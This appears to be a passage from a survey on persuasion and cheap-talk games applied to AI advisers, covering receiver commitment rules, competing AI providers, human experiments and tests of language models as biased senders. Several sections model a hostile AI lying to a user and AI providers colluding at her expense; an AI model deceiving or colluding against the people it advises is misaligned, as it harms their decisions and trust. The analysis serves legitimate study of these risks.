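The sender complies with a strict rule because it would otherwise get no approvals. As before, the sender's approval rate falls by one percentage point for each percentage point of accuracy the receiver gains.

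The rule is hard to keep. Suppose the receiver has announced a standard of 0.9, and the sender offers a test that leaves her only 60 percent sure after a pass. Her expected payoff is then 0.6 from approving and 0.4 from rejecting, so she wants to make an exception. A sender that expects her to give in will go back to the prosecutor's test. She therefore needs something to hold her to the rule, such as a law or a colleague with a veto.

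The receiver also has to commit to her decision rule before the sender moves. *Bayesian Persuasion Followed by Receiver's Mechanism Design* (Yamashita and Zhu, 2022) studies a receiver who commits to how she will respond to the sender's later messages only after she sees the result of its test. If the sender cares only about her action, then in every state it will say whatever leads to the action it likes best, so she gains nothing from the later messages. If its preferences also depend on the state, both sides can gain.

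In *Information Bargaining* (2025), the receiver makes a more direct threat to ignore the sender unless it commits to a signal that gives her a high enough expected payoff. In the approval example, she could insist on a perfect test, and the sender would accept a 30 percent chance of approval rather than none. But if the sender defied her and chose a weaker test that was still useful, she would again be tempted to listen.

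A strict standard can backfire if the sender cannot meet it. Suppose the most informative test available passes 90 percent of good proposals and 20 percent of bad ones, so the receiver is 66 percent sure that a proposal that passes is good. With a standard of 65 percent, she makes the right decision about 82 percent of the time. With a standard of 75 percent, she rejects everything and is right 70 percent of the time, because 70 percent of proposals are bad.

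But a high standard limits the damage when she trusts the wrong sender. A promoter who calls every proposal good wins her approval if she thinks there is at least a 57 percent chance that the sender is an honest adviser. With a standard of 0.9, she would have to be 95 percent sure.

The receiver might instead rely on an intermediary. *Mediated (Anti)Persuasive Communication* (Murra-Anton and Serrano, 2023) models one that shares the receiver's aims, such as a newspaper that does its own research on a bill before it tells the public how to vote. The paper proves that in equilibrium the receiver gains only as much as she would if the intermediary used only its own research. In the approval example, research that is equally accurate for good and bad proposals helps her only if it is right more than 70 percent of the time. If it is right 60 percent of the time, she still decides correctly 70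 percent of the time, and if it is right 80 percent of the time, she decides correctly 80 percent of the time.

### Making approval costly

A receiver who cannot bind herself to a decision rule may be able to make approval damaging to herself. Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris (2017), in *Resisting Persuasion*, describe a regulator who must decide whether to keep a tax break, and lobbyists who always want her to keep it. The numbers are the same as in the approval example. Before the lobbyists commission their report, she can publicly promise to abolish the tax break, so that keeping it would damage her credibility.

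Suppose approving lowers her payoff by κ. She now approves only if her belief is at least (1 + κ)/2, so the lobbyists have to provide stronger evidence. When κ is 0.5, she requires a belief of 0.75, approves 40 percent of the time and makes the right decision 90 percent of the time. But she loses 0.5 on each approval, an average of 0.2 across all decisions, which brings her payoff back to 0.7.

Tsakas and colleagues prove that the two effects always cancel. The sender makes its evidence just strong enough to leave her indifferent between accepting and rejecting after a favourable report. She therefore does no better than if she always rejected, which would give her 0.7 with nothing deducted. People who depend on her decisions still gain, because she makes fewer mistakes. She herself gains only the reward, if any, that she gets for keeping her promise.

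A random cost works better. Suppose the regulator asks for legal advice that will arrive after the lobbyists have commissioned their report. The advice is equally likely to let her keep the tax break at no cost or to raise an objection that would cost her 1 to override. A report like the prosecutor's is favourable 60 percent of the time but persuades her only if the advice raises no objection, so she approves 30 percent of the time. She also approves 30 percent of the time with a conclusive report, because she will pay the cost if she is certain. If objections are slightly more likely than not, the lobbyists strictly prefer the conclusive report. She is then always right and pays the cost in about half of her approvals, so her payoff is about 0.85.

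The best distribution of costs in this example gives her 0.925. The cost is zero half the time and otherwise equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A report strong enough to overcome a cost of κ comes out favourable with probability 0.6/(1 + κ), and the actual cost is no higher than κ with probability (1 + κ)/2. Both happen with probability 0.3 for every κ, so the lobbyists gain nothing by offering weaker evidence than a conclusive report.

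Randomness helps the receiver because the sender has to prepare for the highest cost the receiver might face, while the receiver incurs only the actual cost. The lenient judge in the earlier example gained for a similar reason when the prosecutor could not tell her from a strict one. The regulator would lose this gain if an AI could find out the regulator's actual cost before choosing its evidence.

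### Approving a fixed number

The rules so far assume that the receiver knows what the sender wants. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2026) considers a receiver who doesn't know this or what evidence the sender could produce. She knows only that the sender's payoff is her own plus a bias, which depends on her action and can have any size and direction.

In their example, a chief executive has to cut staff and asks each division's manager to design a way of evaluating employees. One manager may want a large division for the status, and another may want a small one that is easier to run. If the chief executive commits to dismissing 10 percent of each division whatever the evaluations show, managers can influence only who is dismissed, not how many. Their interests agree with the firm's on who should go, so they choose the most useful evaluation they can.

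If the receiver knew exactly what evidence the sender had available, she could get the same result by threatening to take the sender's least favourite action unless the sender provided the best evidence it could. Bergemann and colleagues call this rule "shoot-the-agent" and show that it is fragile. If the receiver overestimates what the sender can produce, she punishes the sender whatever it does.

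Bergemann and colleagues judge a rule by the receiver's regret, the difference between what she gets and what she could have got from the best evidence available to the sender. A receiver who commits to no rule and simply takes the best action after each message can lose the whole value of full information. In the approval example, she loses 0.3 when the prosecutor could have run a perfect test but chose not to. They prove that the rule with the smallest worst-case regret is always a quota, which fixes the share of each action.

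In the approval example, the method gives a quota of about 22.5 percent. The receiver approves that share of proposals, choosing those with the strongest evidence in their favour. If the sender can supply perfect evidence, the receiver is right 92.5 percent of the time. If the sender has no evidence, the receiver has to approve 22.5 percent at random and is right only 61 percent of the time. She never falls more than about 9 percentage points short of what the best available evidence would have allowed.

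The quota works only if the sender cares at least a little whether the receiver is right. The sender in the approval example does not, so a quota leaves it indifferent between giving her good evidence and giving her none. If it chose the worst evidence whenever it was indifferent, her best quota would be zero. The best quota is also zero if the sender's bias can depend on the state in any way. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that their assumption about the bias suits an AI whose training rewarded the style of its output. A quota suits someone who faces many similar decisions better than someone making a single purchase, who could meet it only by tossing a coin.

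### Limiting what an AI can see

A receiver may be unsure whether an AI wants to help or harm her. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies such a receiver, who controls which facts about each case the AI sees. The AI reports how these facts relate to the outcome, and she acts on the report if it is consistent with what she already knows. In the main application, she decides which patients to treat, with payoffs equivalent to those in the approval example.

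Suppose she knows that 30 percent of proposals are good, and she shows the AI a single attribute that 10 percent of proposals have. Without the AI, she would reject every proposal and be right 70 percent of the time. At best, the proposals with the attribute are all good and a friendly AI tells her so, which raises her accuracy to 80 percent. At worst, they are all bad and a hostile AI tells her they are good, which lowers it to 60 percent. The AI cannot persuade her to approve the other 90 percent, because she would need to believe that at least half of them were good. That would be 45 percent of all proposals, and she knows that only 30 percent are good.

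More generally, an attribute that picks out a share q of proposals, up to 30 percent, puts her accuracy between 0.7 − q and 0.7 + q. To get the best average of these two extremes, she should show the AI a 30 percent attribute if the AI is more likely to be friendly than hostile, and nothing otherwise. If she can tolerate only a limited loss of accuracy, an attribute that picks out fewer proposals makes sense.

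The choice is harder when between one third and two thirds of cases are good, because a hostile AI then has more ways to lie. Suppose 40 percent of proposals are good, and exactly those proposals have the attribute. A hostile AI can report that no proposals with the attribute are good and that two thirds of those without it are. The reported average is still 40 percent, so the report passes her check. She then rejects every good proposal and approves every bad one. Without the AI, she would have been right 60 percent of the time.

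Here she should show the AI an attribute that 40 percent of proposals have only if the probability that the AI is hostile is below 1/3. If that probability is between 1/3 and 1/2, she should choose an attribute that just under 20 percent of proposals have, which keeps her accuracy between about 40 and 80 percent. If the probability is above 1/2, she should show the AI nothing. These limits protect her only if she can control what the AI sees and check its report against reliable figures of her own.

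### Rival senders

Suppose the approval example has a second sender that gets 1 whenever the receiver rejects. Both senders commit to tests, and each can add any further test to the other's. If their evidence left the receiver 60 percent sure that a proposal was good, she would approve it. The opponent would then gain by adding a perfect test, because the receiver would reject the 40 percent of these proposals that are bad. If the evidence left her 40 percent sure, she would reject, and the supporter would gain by adding a perfect test. The same reasoning rules out every belief strictly between 0 and 1 in equilibrium, so the receiver is always right.

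In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica show that competing senders never reveal less than they would if they colluded, provided that each sender can bring about any more informative result alone, whatever the others do. Without this condition, competition can leave the receiver with less information.

Competing senders who want the same thing may not reveal everything. If both want approval, both using the prosecutor's test can be an equilibrium. Full revelation by both is also an equilibrium, because neither can take back what the other has shown, but neither has any reason to prefer it.

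Rivals also help the receiver when they can only disclose or withhold evidence. Suppose 80 percent of proposals are good and a supporter has proof of a proposal's quality half the time. The supporter does not help the receiver, because she approves every proposal anyway and is right 80 percent of the time. An opponent with the same evidence would show it to her whenever it was unfavourable, which would raise her accuracy to 90 percent.

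In the approval example, adding an opposing sender does not help the receiver if both senders can only talk. However she responds to their messages, the senders are in a contest where one wants approval and the other wants rejection. Neither cares about quality, so the contest is the same for good and bad proposals, and so is the probability of approval. The receiver learns nothing that would justify approving, so she rejects everything and is right 70 percent of the time.

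Competing senders can be more useful when there are several issues and the senders care about the state. Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that a receiver can learn everything from two biased experts if they are biased in different directions. Suppose a minister has to set budgets for schools and hospitals. Two advisers know the right figures, but one wants to overspend on schools and the other on hospitals. If the minister asks the first adviser only about hospitals and the second only about schools, neither has a reason to lie, however large their biases are.

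More generally, the minister asks each adviser about the combination of budgets on which that adviser agrees with her. She can work out both budgets from the two answers, unless the advisers are biased in the same or exactly opposite directions. The method cannot help with a single yes-or-no decision, because biases there can only be in the same or opposite directions.

The benefits of competition also depend on rivals competing to supply evidence, since rival interpretations of the same evidence tend to cancel out.

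### Competing AI providers

AI providers are seldom exact opposites, and their aims may partly agree with the user's. Collina and colleagues ask when competition between such providers gives her what a perfectly aligned AI would. Their condition is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs comes close to her own. Let Uᵢ be the payoff of provider i and u that of the user. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action a and state θ

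|Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a, θ) + c − u(a, θ)| ≤ ε

Geometrically, her payoff is within ε of the convex hull of the providers' payoffs, up to a constant. No single provider's payoff needs to be close to hers.

In the leading example, a doctor consults AI systems that drug companies have built or sponsored. Each system's utility is higher when the patient does well and when the doctor prescribes its company's drug. Suppose there are three drugs, and each system's utility includes a bonus of 0.2 when the doctor chooses its company's drug. The average bonus across the three systems is the same whichever drug she prescribes, so ε is zero.

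If the third company has no system, the average bonus is 0.1 for the first two drugs and zero for the third. With the best choice of constant, ε is then 0.05. A similar problem arises if the best treatment is no drug, because no company earns a bonus for that outcome.

Collina and colleagues prove three main results that each guarantee the user a payoff in every equilibrium. The first assumes that she talks to all the systems and that a perfectly aligned AI could teach her the best action. Her payoff is then at most 2ε below what that AI would give her. For the doctor with two systems and three drugs, the loss is at most 0.1.

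The proof considers what would happen if one provider switched to the aligned AI's way of answering. The user would learn the best action, and it would not matter which provider had taught her. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so the same must be true of their weighted average:

Σ wᵢ E[Uᵢ after a switch] ≤ Σ wᵢ E[Uᵢ in equilibrium]

Each side is within ε of the user's expected payoff plus the same constant. So if the switch would not raise the average, it would raise her payoff by at most 2ε.

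The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the approval example, no weighted average of the two opposed senders' payoffs comes closer than 0.5 to the receiver's, so this theorem guarantees her nothing. Yet the senders reveal everything if they can commit, although neither cares about the truth.

The second result covers a user with simpler behavior, who honestly reports in each round of conversation how much she expects to gain from each action. At the end she chooses at random, but is more likely to choose actions she expects to gain more from. An aligned AI only needs to give her approximately correct values for her actions, because a small error in her beliefs causes only a small change in what she does. Her payoff is again close to the best possible, but the bound subtracts extra terms for her remaining errors and her random choices. The result also requires, roughly, that her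 information and the AI's overlap rather than complete each other.

This proof requires a conversation far too long to be practical. With two actions, its formulas require about 600 trillion rounds to bring the error in her estimates down to 0.1 with 99 percent probability. Real conversations might reach agreement much sooner, but the theorem does not establish this.

In the third result, the user evaluates all the systems and consults only the one that gives her the highest expected payoff. She again gets within 2ε of the payoff an aligned AI would give her, but this proof needs no assumption about how much such an AI could teach her. If she were doing any worse, any provider could win her over by answering as the aligned AI would, and at least one would gain by doing so.

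In this model, a provider cares about what the decision-maker does, whether or not she picks its system. In the debate method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, by contrast, two AIs argue before a human judge and each is rewarded only for winning.

Collina and colleagues show that the providers have to respond to one another for the judge to be sure of benefiting. In their counterexample, two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor's and defender's payoffs add up exactly to the judge's. Each designs evidence as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because without evidence the judge would convict everyone. The defender reveals just enough to get half of the guilty acquitted along with all the innocent. The judge is right two thirds of the time, as often as she would be with no evidence, whereas in equilibrium she would always be right.

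They also simulated the game in which the user picks one system, using small payoff tables with about three to five states, three to nine actions and up to six AI systems. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical minimum and usually exceeded it. Adding a second system often produced most of the improvement. In the table based on film ratings, about a quarter of the groups of systems gave the user more than her worst equilibrium payoff when the providers took turns improving their strategies.

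### What competition depends on

Collina and colleagues tested whether combinations of AI systems come closer to a person's values than any one system does. They asked a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its answers as the user's values. They then had the model judge the same scenarios under 100 reworded versions of its instructions. The best weighted combination of these versions had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than that of the best single version. When the target was average human ratings of films, the reduction was 71 to 75 percent, depending on how they restricted the weights. A simple average did much worse than the weighted combinations, and for films it did worse than the best single version.

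These results support the idea that diversity helps, but they do not measure ε as the theorems define it. The experiments averaged errors over many cases, while ε is the largest error for any action and state that matters. The experimental weights also came from fitting the combination to known answers. The theorems don't require the user to find the weights, but to check whether the guarantee applies to her, she would have to know her own payoffs and the providers' quite well.

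Enough diversity may be hard to find. It could come from many AI systems whose objectives differ from the user's values by independent errors. Collina and colleagues give a formula for the number needed. With two actions and two states, it takes about 1,000 systems to be 95 percent sure that ε is at most 0.05. Real users choose among far fewer, and systems trained on similar data for similar customers probably share many of their errors. Adding more systems does not average out a shared error. For example, if every provider earns 0.2 more when the user buys something, ε stays at 0.1 however many providers there are.

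Collusion is a danger mainly in the same circumstances. If a weighted average of the providers' payoffs matches the user's exactly, and every weight is positive, the providers cannot all gain by misleading her, because a deal that left every provider better off than honest advice would also leave her better off, which is impossible. But providers that all profit from her buying something can all gain by colluding at her expense.

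She also has to know how each provider's system behaves, which she cannot learn from fixed weights alone. To pick the best one, she has to compare results. She would need to check about 1,600 decisions with each system to tell one that makes her right 92 percent of the time from one that makes her right 90 percent. If she instead picks the system whose answers she finds most convincing, providers compete to be convincing. The listeners Hackenburg and colleagues studied could barely tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones.

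The theorems describe providers that have already reached an equilibrium. According to Collina and colleagues, Hossain and co-authors showed in 2024 that finding an equilibrium between several persuaders, or even the receiver's best response to them, is computationally hard in the worst case. The simulations avoid this problem by using small payoff tables, so they do not show what would happen in a large market. Collina and colleagues also expect that models without commitment may better fit AI systems that remember past conversations and change over time. In the approval example, two opposed senders without commitment tell the receiver nothing.

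## Experiments and market data on human senders and receivers

In equilibrium, a cheap-talk sender whose interests differ enough from the receiver's reveals nothing, and the receiver ignores the message. *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) describes many experiments with monetary stakes in which senders reveal more than the theory predicts and receivers trust them too much. People do communicate less as their interests diverge, as the theory predicts.

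### Talk between strangers with different interests

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, simplified the Crawford–Sobel model for the laboratory. The sender sees a number that is equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and sends a message about it. The receiver then picks a whole number from 1 to 9. If she misses the sender's number by x, she gets 110 − 10x^1.4 points. The sender's payoff has the same form but is highest when her choice exceeds the number by a fixed bias. The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 participants, mostly UCLA undergraduates, and no two people played each other more than once.

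| Sender's bias | Correlation of number and message, predicted | Observed | Receiver's average payoff, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

The predictions come from the most informative equilibrium, which at a bias of 4 is babbling. A receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 would average 71.6 points whatever the bias. Listening therefore raised her average by about 30 points at a bias of 0.5 and 12 points at a bias of 2, but lowered it by 6 at a bias of 4. A receiver who knows how senders talk and updates her beliefs correctly cannot lose on average by listening. Senders with a bias of 4 earned 7 points more than they would have from babbling.

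The messages did carry some information. Cai and Wang report how often each message went with each number at a bias of 4. A receiver who knew these frequencies and chose the best action after each message would have averaged about 77 points. The actual receivers allowed for exaggeration, but not enough. When senders said 9, which they did in 57 percent of cases, the true number averaged 6.0 and receivers chose 6.6 on average. When senders said 5, the true number averaged 3.3 and receivers chose 4.3 on average.

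Senders also revealed more information than they had to. If they had all said 9 regardless of the number, and receivers had reacted to a 9 as they did in the experiment, receivers would have averaged at most about 62 points by Cai and Wang's figures. The receivers' actual loss is therefore probably smaller than what they would lose to a sender that revealed nothing.

Cai and Wang explain these mistakes by differences in how far people think ahead. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A slightly more strategic sender with a bias of 4 says 7 when the number is 3, because a receiver who believes the message will choose 7. A receiver who expects this subtracts 4 from whatever she hears, which gives her the wrong number when the sender is honest. Many participants therefore misread each other when the types are paired at random. About 75 percent of participants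 fitted one of these types or a more sophisticated one.

Practice did not help receivers much. In a session of 31 rounds at a bias of 4, both players saw the true number and each other's payoff after every round. Receivers averaged 67.8 points in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six, and Cai and Wang found no clear trend. The sender's expertise did not seem to explain receivers' trust either. In another session, the sender's information was sometimes wrong, and receivers relied on messages about as much as before.

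This loss does not always occur, however. When Cai and Wang made large misses less costly, receivers facing a bias of 4 earned about as much as they would have by ignoring the messages. The stakes were also modest. In the 31-round session, which paid well by the experiment's standards, participants earned between $12.70 and $45.10 on top of a $5 fee.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese participants, though play was closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with three states. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* concludes from 25 years of experiments that the intervals Crawford and Sobel predict have little or no support. Senders instead tend to add some amount to the true number, so a receiver who knew that amount could subtract it to recover the true number.

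Guilt or the effort of lying may keep human senders from lying more. Blume, Lai and Lim describe an experiment in which Wang, Spezio and Camerer used eye tracking and found that senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies. This could mean that the senders felt guilty or that lying was hard work. Neither would necessarily restrain an AI sender, so human honesty in these games is weak evidence about how much an AI would reveal.

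### Shared meanings, buyers and rival senders

People with common interests usually learn to communicate instead of staying in the babbling equilibrium. In an experiment that Blume, Lai and Lim describe, six senders and six receivers were randomly paired over 20 rounds. Both players earned money only if the receiver chose the action that suited the state. The two available messages, A and B, had no agreed meaning. Pairs succeeded 48 percent of the time in the first round, about as often as by guessing, and 95 percent of the time in the last. All participants could see which messages senders had used in each state in earlier rounds, and this record helped them settle on a common code.

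Shared language can also make people easier to exploit. Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz let sellers who knew the quality of an asset talk to buyers before the buyers made an offer. Theory predicts no trade with or without this talk, but in the laboratory talking led to more trades, largely because buyers believed exaggerated claims and often bid more than the asset was worth. The total gains from trade rose at the buyers' expense.

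In another experiment from the survey, receivers kept following a sender's recommendations even when the recommendation itself showed that following it was a mistake. This "sucker behavior" lasted through 40 rounds, although they could see a record of how senders in general had behaved.

Adding a second sender has mixed effects. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with privately known biases reported on the same number to one receiver. The senders exaggerated more as the rounds went on, until communication broke down. Blume, Lai and Lim note that receivers still did well by averaging the two reports. Averaging works when the senders exaggerate by similar amounts in opposite directions, but it would fail if both exaggerated in the same direction.

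Two experiments tested Battaglini's method of asking two biased experts about different issues. Lai, Lim and Wang found that receivers generally identified the state more often with two senders than with one, and that receivers did best when each sender could speak only about its own issue. Vespa and Wilson found that the method worked reasonably well when each sender shared the receiver's interests on one of the two issues as presented. When participants had to recombine the issues to find the shared interests, full revelation disappeared and senders exaggerated. In theory, the presentation should make no difference. A receiver using this method may therefore have to work out which question to ask each adviser.

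### Commitment and proof in one experiment

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, varied both the sender's commitment and the receiver's ability to check the sender's claims. Their game is similar to the approval example. A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the ball's colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red.

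Senders first announce a rule for what they will say about each colour. They then see the ball and can privately change their message. The message comes from the announced rule with a known probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, and otherwise from the revision. In half of the versions, senders may say anything, while in the other half they can leave the message blank but cannot misstate the colour. The 384 participants, all New York University undergraduates, each played 25 rounds of one version with changing partners. They earned $36.55 on average, including a $10 fee.

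To measure how much senders revealed, Fréchette and colleagues used the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make. A value of 1 means the message reveals the colour, and 0 means it reveals nothing useful. The results are for the last ten rounds.

| Chance that the announced rule applies | Sender may lie: predicted | Observed | Sender may only withhold: predicted | Observed |
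|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Stronger commitment led senders to reveal more when they could lie and less when they could only withhold information, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that a ban on lying should not matter under full commitment, because a sender who cannot lie can still copy the prosecutor's strategy by leaving the message blank for every red ball and half of the blue ones. Yet senders in the experiment revealed more than twice as much when they could not lie. This result is an argument, missed by the standard models, for rules against false claims.

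Much of the gap comes from senders who did not take advantage of commitment. When the announced rule had an 80 percent chance of applying and senders could lie, about 30 percent of their strategies amounted to announcing that they would say "red" whatever the colour, which gave the receiver no reason to believe them. About 46 percent were close to the best strategy. When senders could withhold the colour but not lie about it, about a third of the strategies revealed it under both the announced rule and the revision, and so gave up the advantage of hiding some of the information. Fréchette and colleagues call such senders "commitment blind", but cannot tell whether the senders misunderstood commitment, misjudged the receivers or found the task too complicated.

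Senders seem to do better when the task is simpler. Fréchette and colleagues cite an experiment by Nguyen in which senders chose from a short menu of ready-made rules. A large share chose the best rule given how receivers behaved, which was one that revealed only part of the truth.

Receivers understood commitment better than many senders did. When the announced rule always applied, they were much more likely to guess red after stronger evidence. When it applied only 20 percent of the time, they largely disregarded it. They did not follow Bayes' rule exactly, though. Most guessed red when their belief in red exceeded a threshold, which differed from person to person.

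A more skilled sender would have told these receivers more, as the models of noisy receivers also predict. The receivers' thresholds varied, so evidence that left a Bayesian exactly undecided failed to persuade many of them. Fréchette and colleagues estimate that the most profitable rule for a fully committed sender who could lie would have scored 0.60 on their measure, while the actual senders averaged 0.34. When Fréchette and colleagues raised the belief at which guessing red became worthwhile from 1/2 to 3/4 in a further treatment, the results again fitted the theory's prediction that a stricter receiver gets better evidence.

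A sender's skill therefore has opposite effects on receivers in the two kinds of game. Receivers in Cai and Wang's cheap-talk game benefited from information that a better strategist would have kept back, while those in Fréchette and colleagues' experiment lost information because the senders were poor strategists. But unlike ordinary chatbot users, the receivers in that experiment could see the announced rule on the screen and knew exactly how likely it was to apply.

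### Silence in the laboratory and in shops

Fréchette and colleagues report that, in experiments on disclosure, senders typically reveal less than the reasoning behind unraveling implies. Jin, Luca and Martin test that reasoning directly in one of these experiments, published in 2021. The sender knows a number, can either prove it or stay silent, and earns more when the receiver guesses high. Senders proved high numbers and hid low ones. Receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, so senders earned more by hiding low numbers.

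Jin, Luca and Martin found that many receivers remained too trusting unless they repeatedly learned what silent senders had been hiding. This limits what we can learn about ordinary life from experiments with many rounds and full feedback. A shopper who buys a product without a safety rating may never find out what the rating would have been, so she gets few chances to correct her mistake.

Fréchette and colleagues' game could hardly have exposed a lack of suspicion, so the 0.90 in their table is little evidence that receivers there were less naive. Two balls in three are blue, so a receiver who reads nothing into a blank message still guesses blue, as a suspicious receiver would. In Jin, Luca and Martin's game, the receiver had to estimate a quantity, so naivety could cost her money.

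Senders may also disclose evidence in a form that is hard to use. Fréchette and colleagues cite two experiments, by Jin, Luca and Martin and by de Clippel and Rozen, in which senders deliberately obscured evidence that receivers could in principle verify. Senders in the second experiment had full commitment, so senders can plan to obscure evidence in advance as well as do it at the last minute. In *Essays in strategic information transmission*, Burdea studied messages that receivers could verify only in part. Behaviour was closer to the theory when the sender, rather than the receiver, chose what to verify.

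In market data, the senders are professionals and the stakes are real. Fréchette and colleagues cite Mathios's study of nutrition labels and Jin and Leslie's study of restaurant hygiene grades as cases in which unraveling failed. Mathios looked at salad dressings before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Makers of low-fat dressings had labelled them voluntarily, while most fattier dressings had no label. After labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost sales.

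The sales figures do not prove that shoppers had been fooled. If labelling is so costly that dressings with moderate and high fat content both go unlabelled, a perfectly rational shopper would judge them all by their average fat content. After the labelling law, she would buy less of the fattiest dressings and more of the moderate ones. To show that shoppers were naive, a study would have to find that they had thought too well of unlabelled dressings as a group.

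Brown, Camerer and Lovallo came closer to such a test by studying films that distributors released without first showing them to critics. Critics reviewed these films later, so the researchers could compare them with other films of similar quality. The withheld films earned more at the American box office than the comparison predicted. If audiences had correctly inferred the films' average quality from the missing reviews, withholding would have brought no general advantage. However, distributors chose which films to withhold, and they may have picked films whose audiences pay little attention to critics. That would explain some of the extra revenue even if no one misinterpreted the missing reviews.

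Researchers using market data cannot observe what buyers believed or what sellers expected. Experimenters can ask participants about both, but they use students and small sums. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, it is useful that both suggest people infer too little from a sender's silence. Neither gives a reliable estimate of how much people lose when a sender carefully chooses what to withhold.

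### Advisers who explain shared data

The other experiments concern what the sender knows or lets the receiver find out. *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested whether a sender can mislead a receiver who already has the same data. Participants played advisers and investors. Both saw a made-up company's successes and failures over ten years and knew that its chief executive had changed once in that time. The investor estimated the chance of success under the current chief executive. The adviser sent the investor an account of when the change took place and of the chances of success before and after it.

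Some advisers earned more when the investor's estimate was high, some when it was low, and some when it was accurate. The investor did not know which kind he had. In one version of the experiment, the adviser knew the process that generated the data. In the other, she knew only what the investor knew, and he was aware of this.

Suppose the chief executive changed in year 6, and the true chance of success was 66 percent before the change and 50 percent after it. An adviser who wants a high estimate could say that the change came in year 3 and that the chance of success rose from 33 to 72 percent. The earlier date credits the current chief executive with some of the predecessor's successes, and the low figure for the predecessor makes the story fit the record better.

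Barron and Fries found that advisers did adjust their stories in this way, and that it worked. Investors whose adviser wanted a high estimate gave higher estimates than those whose adviser wanted a low one. This was true even when the adviser had no information of her own, so a rational investor could have ignored her and studied the chart himself.

Investors found stories more convincing when they fitted the data better, as the theory of model persuasion predicts. Barron and Fries confirmed this by varying the fit of the stories. They also compared claims about the company's prospects with and without an explanation of the record, and found good explanations more persuasive than bad ones. But investors sometimes preferred a story that fitted slightly worse, and advisers seemed to allow for this.

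In one task, investors saw the true process next to an adviser's account and chose the adviser's account as closer to the truth 49 percent of the time. Even a good statistician would sometimes choose wrongly, because ten years of partly random results often fit a false account as well as the true one. The gap between investors with differently motivated advisers is better evidence of manipulation than the 49 percent figure, since it depends on who was paying the adviser and not on the company.

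Barron and Fries tried to protect investors by telling them what the adviser stood to gain, by nudging them, or by giving them private information about the company. None of these measures brought the average investor closer to the truth, and in an earlier version of the paper they conclude that narrative persuasion is "difficult to protect against". In the theory of cheap talk, a receiver who knows the sender's motives does not lose on average. The failure of the first measure is therefore the most worrying for that theory, since these investors knew the adviser's motive and still could not correct for it.

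Competition looked more promising, because an adviser who faced a rival account that fitted the data well made her own fit better and biased her claim less. Barron and Fries chose the rival account, so the result does not show how two self-interested advisers would behave against each other.

Investors whose adviser had an interest in misleading them ended up further from the truth than those whose adviser wanted them to be accurate. This result does not show whether the investors would have done better with no adviser, which is the comparison used in the theorems about listening.

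The experiment also helped the investor by making his adviser find a good story by eye. With ten years of data and a single change of chief executive, a short program can try every possible date for the change and find the best-fitting story for any claim the adviser wants to make.

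## Tests of AI systems as persuaders

Human senders in laboratory games often miss the strategy that would earn them the most, and many seem reluctant to lie. An AI system might have neither limitation. Some researchers have tested this by giving AI systems the sender's role in the formal games, for which theory gives exact predictions. Others have had AI systems talk with people, which is closer to ordinary use but makes the results harder to compare with those predictions.

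### Language models in the Crawford–Sobel game

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, eight language models played the sender in the Crawford–Sobel game. Each time, a model saw a state between 0 and 1, its own bias and the payoff rule, then wrote one short message. The researchers collected 39,569 responses across five levels of bias. They estimated what a receiver who knew how each model communicates would conclude from its messages, since no receiver took part.

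The score for the information in the messages ranges from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 percent of its responses.

| Sender's bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information predicted | Information observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
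| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows. They revealed less as their bias grew, as the theory predicts, but never came close to the predicted level. Telling them to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

Most messages stated the true number plus the bias. If the state was 0.5 and the bias 0.12, the model typically wrote 0.62. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the state. Even a receiver who took the number literally would do better than in equilibrium. At a bias of 0.12, her mean squared error would be about 0.014, compared with 0.035 in equilibrium, where the sender reveals only which of two intervals the state is in.

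This candour did not leave the models worse off either. With a bias of 0.12, the sender's expected loss is 0.014 if the receiver subtracts the bias, compared with 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium. In theory, full revelation breaks down because a receiver who subtracts 0.12 gives the sender a reason to add 0.24. A model that sends one message and never learns what the receiver did with it cannot discover this from experience. The test therefore doesn't show what the same models would do where vagueness would benefit them.

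Some of the models could play the equilibrium when the researchers described it. The researchers told them that the sender should divide the range into a given number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 percent. Two other reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did so less often. The four non-reasoning models almost never did.

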